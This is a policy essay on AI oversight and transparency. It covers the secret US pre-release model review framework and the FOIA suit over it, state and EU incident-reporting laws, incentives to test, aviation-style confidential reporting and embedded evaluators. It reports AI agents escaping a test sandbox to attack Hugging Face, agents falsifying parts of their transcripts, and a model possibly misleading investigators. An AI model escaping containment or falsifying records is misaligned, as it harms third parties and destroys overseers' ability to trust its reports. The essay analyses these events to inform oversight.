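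- **A voluntary framework.** Developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" received it. They would choose those partners together with the government.

The order classifies only the benchmarking and does not state that the framework should be classified. It also rules out using this section of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. PBS reported that the White House said at the time that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

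The new review covers fewer risks than CAISI's work did. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, while CAISI was also one of the government's main ways of assessing biological weapons risks and other threats from AI. Within about a week of the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies put the order into effect. The public therefore lost reports on more kinds of risk than the new review was designed to measure.

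Events soon raised doubts about how voluntary the government's role was. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide as a result. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on a power never before used to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit new models to partners approved by the government. Any company deciding whether to join the finished framework would have remembered these actions, even though they did not take place under it.

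On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and helps coordinate repairs. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. Protect Democracy argues that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it without knowing how the programme worked.

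### The framework and the lawsuit

The administration had finished its framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline, but had decided not to publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and officials planned to go through the final version with companies on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported.

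Critics also worried about competition. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies benefited because they had read the rules. A small developer hoping for early access to another company's model could not know how to qualify. The advantage is real, but it probably matters less to developers whose models are too weak to be covered or have public weights, since the framework reportedly excludes open models.

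On 9 September, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

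Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the names of the participants. It did not request the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It sued the agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and a response by the end of the month.

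Its argument about safety was based on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. But nobody outside the process could tell whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure, so evaluators could not know whether their own work duplicated the review or filled a gap.

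The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the letter and Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy had posted online. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
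| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. By then the group had narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, so either the agencies have no such document or their search did not find it.

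### How convincing the exemptions are

By citing Exemption 1, the government claimed that at least part of the framework was classified. It warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the wording for Top Secret documents. Yet in August the White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that not everything unclassified had to be broadcast.

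The official may have been careless, the framework may include the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Order 13526 allows classification after a request only if the government has not already released the information and a senior official takes part in a document-by-document review. The date of classification would help a judge decide between these explanations.

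Protect Democracy had argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, partly because the government had shown it to private companies. This supports the argument but doesn't prove it, since companies can employ people with clearances. Whether the 28 messages are classified is also in question, because most were emails and officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email. If the officials used a secure system, they can tell the judge.

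The other exemptions have less to do with danger. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the same 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber threat information. A framework written by officials does not obviously count as that kind of information, though some passages might. Exemption 4 protects the list of partners because officials drew it from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber office. That is a commercial reason, even though the companies supplied the lists for national security purposes.

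Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order fairly well, because the order was unfinished and included discussion with government lawyers. It fits the finished framework less well, because courts have generally not let agencies use its protection for internal deliberations to hide rules they are applying. The separate privilege for communications with the president is broader and can cover final documents, so the government may still win on that ground.

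The least convincing claim is that officials could not separate out any part of the seven-page document for release. The published order already contains the framework's purpose, the 30-day limit and the plan to choose trusted partners. The document puts that order into effect and probably repeats some of this, and releasing those parts would give an adversary no new information. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

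### CAISSI after the framework

The testing centre, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, was becoming less independent as well as less public. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran on 8 November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and that its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

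Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. If the centre still published its methods and results, outsiders would at least have some way to notice changes to its findings.

The administration did publish some of its dealings with AI companies. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on safety, and the White House announced what they had agreed. By the end of the year, each company would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and would aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This disclosure makes it harder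 to argue that the terms and deadlines of another voluntary arrangement are too dangerous to reveal.

The same statement repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages, so the assessment matters to almost everyone, but people cannot check it without the supporting analysis.

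### Which parts of the framework could be public

The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported. Few of the critics disagree. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified. She asks whether developers, their customers and members of Congress could find out:

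- what makes a model subject to review;
- how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out;
- who gets early access, and by what criteria;
- how a developer can challenge a decision;
- what the public will learn, and when.

The government could name the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping its test questions secret. De Mooy compares this with export controls, under which officials have for decades published limits on encryption strength and computer performance but classified their assessment methods. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an exporter can look up the length of an encryption key, but the hacking ability a model shows depends partly on how hard someone tries to bring it out. Training compute is easier to measure, but De Mooy points out that developers can improve a model after training without crossing a compute limit. The government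 could publish a compute figure so that developers know when to contact it, then use the secret tests to decide whether the model is covered. This would keep the questions secret, and probably the exact passing score.

Security is a poor reason for hiding how long a review can take, especially since the order already states the 30-day limit. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. Some governments might prefer the opposite default for a model that could cause mass casualties. Whichever default applies, developers and the public have a strong interest in knowing it, and an attacker would gain nothing from that knowledge.

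De Mooy proposes a fixed set of outcomes, from permission to proceed to restriction under a named law, with written reasons for each. Immediately announcing that officials had restricted an unreleased model could encourage spies to steal it. That risk justifies delaying the notice or leaving out the technical reasons, but not staying silent about a model already on sale, because its customers will notice when it stops working, as Anthropic's did in June.

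Security is a reasonable argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. A thief seeking an unreleased model might find it easier to break into a hospital or a local utility with early access than into the developer. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had access in early August, so some were probably poorly defended. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not help a thief much, and it would let rejected organisations see whether officials had treated them fairly. Members of Congress could check the names in private.

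The right to appeal, the deadline and the authority that hears the case could be public. The evidence in a particular appeal might have to stay secret, but the developer needs enough of it to respond. De Mooy would allow only narrow national security redactions in the written explanation a developer receives.

**Annual statistics.** De Mooy proposes, at a minimum, yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. So few companies build frontier models that readers might guess which company a figure refers to. Officials could delay a figure that would expose an unreleased model, but if readers guess which company had a long review, the harm is mainly commercial. The figures would show whether the government was using its 30 days or approving everything almost immediately.

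Protect Democracy asked for the administration's legal authority, which is not on De Mooy's list and has the weakest case for secrecy of all. Lawyers' confidential advice may be privileged, but naming the statute that officials think authorises a programme would not help anyone attack a computer network, and Congress needs to know the statute to judge whether they are right.

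## Reporting to a regulator in confidence

The White House kept its rules for reviewing AI models private. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain risks and incidents to an authority. The public can read and debate these laws, but not most of the reports.

Lawmakers who want confidential reporting have to decide what triggers a report, how much detail it needs, how soon it is due, who may see it, how they may use it, and what the public will learn from the reports in aggregate. These choices affect one another. Developers may accept a broad trigger if the reports are short and private, but they have reason to resist it if the state could use a report to sue them.

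### The state laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

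All three laws cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and they put extra duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

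- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the reporting duties in SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

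| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
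| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
| What the law lets officials pass to other parts of government | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
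| Yearly aggregate report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from the states' public records laws.

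### What counts as an incident

The three laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

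Under this definition, if spies stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft that causes a loss of property.

California's legislators narrowed the reporting duty to satisfy the bill's opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee still described incident reporting as a way to identify potential harms before they escalated into catastrophes. Three of the four categories can provide little early warning, because they apply only after harm has occurred.

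The legislators also dropped a requirement for developers to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. Large developers now send the state confidential summaries instead. In the final law, the legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety". That may be a reason to withhold technical details, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a developer carried out an assessment, or its general conclusion. The high-level public reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would have protected the same secrets while telling the public more.

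### How much detail, and how soon

An incident report under the state laws can be brief. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further information. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. The final law only has another department recommend changes to certain terms, such as "frontier model", and "critical safety incident" is not one of them. By contrast, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new office write rules and consider additional reporting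 requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask for fuller reports without a new law.

The reporting period also starts earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so it might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. A developer in the other two states has to report within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred. It may not know much by then, but an agency could still use the early notice to warn other possible victims.

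### Who may use the reports

California and Illinois restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know their contents, and New York restricts them to authorised staff. These rules protect against leaks, which matter more if one agency holds summaries from every leading developer.

None of the three laws bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to sue for a fine. New York's office must consider passing reports to its attorney general. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to do so. This leniency toward small developers may be unintentional.

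The public gets at most a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. The agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They send the report to the legislature and the governor, and California's committee expected that state's report to be public. The report's usefulness depends on how the law defines an incident, because a total of zero could mean that models behaved well or that what they did fell outside the definition.

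### The European duties

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the act.

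The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that developers must report an incident even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that their model was responsible.

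A signatory's first report can be short, but the code also requires a final report that analyses the cause. Regulators therefore get a quick warning, and engineers don't have to guess at explanations while they are still containing the problem. The AI Office also receives a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards before the developer places the model on the market.

*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this with European data protection law, under which companies that report a breach are not automatically punished, but cautions that the principle is untested.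 The principle is also weaker than immunity, because the Commission could still investigate whatever the report revealed.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably did not require a report, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents and an uninvolved company had suffered the consequences. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, so only California's could have applied.

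The incident did not cause the injuries or large-scale damage that three of the four categories require. That leaves the category for deceptive models, and the incident must meet every part of it.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may instead have used every available means to solve the task. Deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's intentions, and the early public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

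The incident probably occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests turned off, but it wanted to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

They think the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a gain in hacking ability were enough, almost any improvement in a model might qualify.

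OpenAI's critics could reply that the agents did two things named in the definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. Only the scale was missing, the critics could add, and the category is supposed to cover warning signs rather than completed catastrophes. Both this reading and Arnold and Llerena's are reasonable, and the developer must choose between them first. If it decides that an event does not qualify, it will not file a report, and the state may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

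Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer work out whether a model deceived it, or whether an event increased the risk of catastrophe, before it has to send any information. They argue that reporting should give officials the additional information they often need to answer those questions.

The European code fits the incident better, because a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a developer places on the European market, and one of the two models was unreleased. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

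The other breaches of 2026, including those by Anthropic's and Google's models, would probably have fallen outside California's definition for the same reason. California could therefore publish an aggregate report showing no critical safety incidents for a year when several developers' models broke into real organisations. Companies may have reported some of these events voluntarily, but outsiders can't easily check because the reports are exempt from public records requests.

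### What a better trigger would catch

A report on the Hugging Face incident would have added little even if the law had required one. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to send California a few sentences. It published a summary on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena list what that summary left open, including some questions from the researcher Stephen Casper:

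- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those of public models?
- How did OpenAI detect and stop the attack, and how long did each step take?
- Had there been similar incidents before?
- How would OpenAI make it safe to restart testing?

OpenAI and outside investigators later published fuller reports voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, a company that explains itself attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing.

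One proposal would base the trigger for reporting on what is most likely to change officials' or the public's understanding of the risk. A developer would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or showed that safety and security measures had failed. Theft of a model or loss of control would always count, even if no one was injured. Deception could be enough to trigger a report, but a developer would not have to establish deception for an event to be reportable.

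A trigger this broad could give a small agency more reports than it can handle, because models often do unexpected things in tests. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting effort to the severity of the incident. Many incidents would need only a brief notice or an entry in a periodic report, while the most severe would need a rapid report and a thorough follow-up. The regulator could adjust the categories as it learned which events were informative, and could investigate when it needed more information. That seems workable, but only if the agency has staff who can tell which brief notices need further investigation.

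### When a duty to report discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues warned that companies might test less if they had to disclose what they found. A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose a test costs a developer c and finds a hazard with probability p. Fixing the hazard is worth B to the developer, and reporting it costs R. If the developer honestly fixes and reports whatever it finds, it gains from testing when

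p(B − R) > c

With the invented numbers p = 0.1, B = 50 and c = 2, the developer tests only if R is below 30. At R = 30, the test has a one in ten chance of a net benefit of 20, which is worth 2 on average and only covers the test's cost.

Suppose a public report would cost the developer 40: 20 from bad publicity, 15 from lawsuits and fines, and 5 in staff time. If confidentiality cuts the publicity cost to 5 rather than zero, because the report might still leak, the total cost of reporting, R, falls to 25. If the report stays public but limited immunity cuts the legal cost to 8, R falls only to 33.

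| Rule | R | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0 | 3 |
| Public report | 40 | −1 |
| Public report with limited immunity | 33 | −0.3 |
| Confidential report | 25 | 0.5 |
| Confidential report with limited immunity | 18 | 1.2 |

With no duty to report, this developer tests and repairs its model, but nobody outside learns about the hazard. If the law requires a public report, the developer stops testing, and the hazard stays in the model. If the report is confidential instead, testing is still worthwhile for the developer, and the regulator learns about the hazard. With different numbers, immunity could matter more than confidentiality.

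Immunity can also be too broad. A developer values a repair partly because it prevents lawsuits over the harm an unrepaired model would do. If the law excused that harm as well, B might fall from 50 to 35, and testing would lose 0.3 on average even with R at 18. Legislators should therefore limit what the state can do with a report but leave the developer liable for harm from hazards it did not fix.

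Confidentiality works less well for rare hazards. Rearranging the condition shows that the developer tests only if R is below B − c/p. When p falls to 0.04, that limit is zero, so the developer would not test even if reporting cost nothing. Many catastrophic hazards may be this unlikely, and most of their harm would fall on people outside the company, so the law has to require developers to test for them.

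A developer will comply with a testing requirement only if the penalty it expects for refusing is larger than the cost of testing. In the example with a public report, testing costs the developer 1 on average. If the units are millions of dollars, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would leave the developer indifferent between testing and refusing, even if the state caught every violation.

The developer could also comply with a weak test, say one that costs 0.5 and finds the hazard only one time in a hundred. With a public report, the developer loses 0.4 on average from the weak test and 1 from the rigorous one, so it prefers the weak one. With R at 18, it gains 1.2 from the rigorous test and loses about 0.2 from the weak one. A minimum standard for tests and a confidential channel for the results therefore support each other.

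SB 53 has a weak form of minimum testing. Its quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. But a large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses risk from internal use, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. In effect, each developer sets its own minimum. Arnold and Llerena want the law to set it instead. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, which would reduce R.

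The model leaves out a developer's own concern for safety and the risk that someone else will find the hazard first, both of which encourage testing. Nobody has measured R for a real developer, so the model can show which rules help but not how much they help.

### Confidential reports in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, has dealt with this problem for about 50 years. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

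The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA analysts with long experience of aviation read the report and sometimes telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report. They remove names and other identifying details before the report enters a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it, without identifying the reporter.

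The immunity is narrow. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, but if it learns of the violation another way, it can still record a finding against them. It will waive the fine or licence suspension if:

- the person filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

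Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached. The system has received about two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The reports cannot be used to estimate how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. It is also hard to know how many crashes the system has prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

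The most useful lesson for AI is to separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish. The state laws separate the two imperfectly or, in Illinois, not at all. A neutral body could receive reports of near misses, and the law could bar attorneys general from using those reports as evidence but still let them investigate by other means.

Removing names would protect an AI company much less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots might have misread a particular chart, but only a few companies could have run a test in which an unreleased model hacked a real organisation, so many readers could identify the company from the description alone. A detailed account of how a model escaped might also help an attacker, while publishing a pilot's mistake carries little risk of that.

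The aviation system protects individuals, while the AI laws place the duty on companies, whose decisions are often deliberate. OpenAI chose to run its agents without their usual safeguards, though it did not intend them to attack Hugging Face. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such an incident counts as inadvertent. Aviation also has a separate agency that investigates accidents, which American AI regulators lack, so voluntary reports are only one source of evidence in aviation.

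### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

Before any incident occurs, a developer may discover that a model can do something dangerous. In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system for handling such discoveries called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities are abilities that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software.

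Under the proposal, developers and others who found such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, some voluntarily and others because the law required it. The coordinator would assess the evidence and pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. If a new model could find flaws in banking software, for example, banks and their suppliers could start fixing them before the model's release. The proposal borrows from coordinated disclosure of software flaws, but the remedy is often different because developers may want to keep a useful capability in the model, so everyone else needs time to prepare for it.

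No American institution does all of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The closest substitutes are the voluntary review under Trump's 2026 order and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, which handles software flaws rather than reports about what models can do. Developers can also warn defenders directly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

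These arrangements mostly concern hacking. A developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no equally developed channel for reporting this, although it could approach the government's testing centre. The ability might appear in the states' internal-use summaries, but only if the developer had assessed it as a risk from its own use of the model. The AI Office's pre-market reports cover a wider range of risks, but they may arrive too late for preparations that take a long time.

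### Reports that nobody acts on

Critics can fairly object that a confidential report achieves nothing if the agency receiving it cannot act on it or tell anyone else. Soviet officials knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods but did not fix it. None of the three state laws lets the agency order a developer to repair a model or stop using it. Officials can seek fines for breaking the reporting rules, but not for the danger a report describes.

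State officials can at least send incident reports to other parts of government. Arnold and Llerena are puzzled that some states restrict the sharing of information about internal use, which may be the most relevant to national security. California and Illinois authorise officials to share incident reports but do not mention internal-use summaries, and both limit access to people with a need to know. An official might argue that a federal expert has such a need, but a cautious agency would probably keep the summary to itself. New York expressly allows officials to share both kinds of report with other government bodies, and exempts the reports from its public records law once they have been shared.

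Federal agencies have more expertise and more power to act than state ones, but they may not make the information more useful to the public. CAISI, for example, could assess a worrying summary but was not publishing its own research in late 2026. Federal involvement could also reduce what the states receive. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a federal testing agreement might block a report to California. California can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule does not require them to send reports to the state. New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

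State agencies could build some expertise of their own. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their programmes, and these fees could pay for technical staff without drawing on the state's general budget. But hiring separate teams in three states to read nearly identical reports would be wasteful. Arnold and Llerena favour using outside auditors for some of this work and sharing selected information with allies. The EU AI Act already lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

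They also want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly worked through the available facts and identified many of the questions investigators needed to ask. Few of them could have contributed if OpenAI had told only a state agency.

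## Independent evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted records of what its agents had done. The investigators published their conclusions but only short extracts from the records. Independent evaluators generally work this way, studying evidence that has to stay secret and telling the public what they concluded.

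Most evaluators have worked from outside, testing a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with privileged access to its models, staff and records. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. An outsider who tests only the public version cannot check whether a developer's published tests reflect how it actually uses its models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, thinks they may not.

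### When to believe an evaluator

Readers who cannot see the evidence need some reason to think that the developer did not shape the conclusion. They can ask whether the arrangement meets six conditions:

- Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, or the evaluator can afford to lose the work.
- The evaluator gets the evidence it asks for, not just what the developer selects.
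- The evaluator decides how to test and what counts as a failure.
- The developer cannot block or rewrite the conclusions.
- The published report shows where the developer removed something and whether the gap matters.
- The developer cannot punish the evaluator, or employees who talk to it, for an unwelcome finding.

Even honest evaluations can mislead if the developer chooses the evaluators and controls what they publish. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a competent evaluator clears 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. A favourable report should raise your confidence that the model is safe from 50 to about 83 per cent.

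Now suppose the developer privately hires three such evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. An unsafe model would get at least one favourable report 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a safe model almost always would. The same report should then raise your confidence that the model is safe to only about 67 per cent, even though all three evaluators did their jobs properly. If the developer had to announce every evaluation at the start, readers would notice the missing reports.

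Marked redactions are useful, but a report can also leave out evidence without marking the omission. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Anthropic's later report on the risks of automating AI research had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

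### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much an evaluator's findings can depend on access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried it out. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models.

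On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were. The report therefore contains little about whether a similar incident could happen again.

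OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. OpenAI had selected all the transcripts. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was. They proposed a wider set, but OpenAI thought it would take too long to assemble. The investigators agreed to continue without it as long as they could describe the gap.

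OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. This time they sampled 15 messages that agents had sent about the attack, and found the senders of only 3 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and shared them during a third visit on 15 and 16 August. METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90 per cent.

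Most of the published analysis comes from that last visit. The fuller data also showed that some agents had falsified small parts of their transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days, METR could have published only a tentative account based on less than a third of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for checking the investigators' criticism and acting on it, but it could have refused.

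The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They had far too much material to read, so they used agents for much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Another company's model would have been more independent, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

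OpenAI could redact any non-public information. For example, it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR stated that the report noted any other redactions important to its conclusions.

In a footnote, METR explained that it depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stood by its conclusions. It had made a similar admission about its earlier review of four companies' internal models, in which it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Few evaluators are this candid, but METR still hoped to be invited back when it judged which redactions mattered.

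### The dispute over publication

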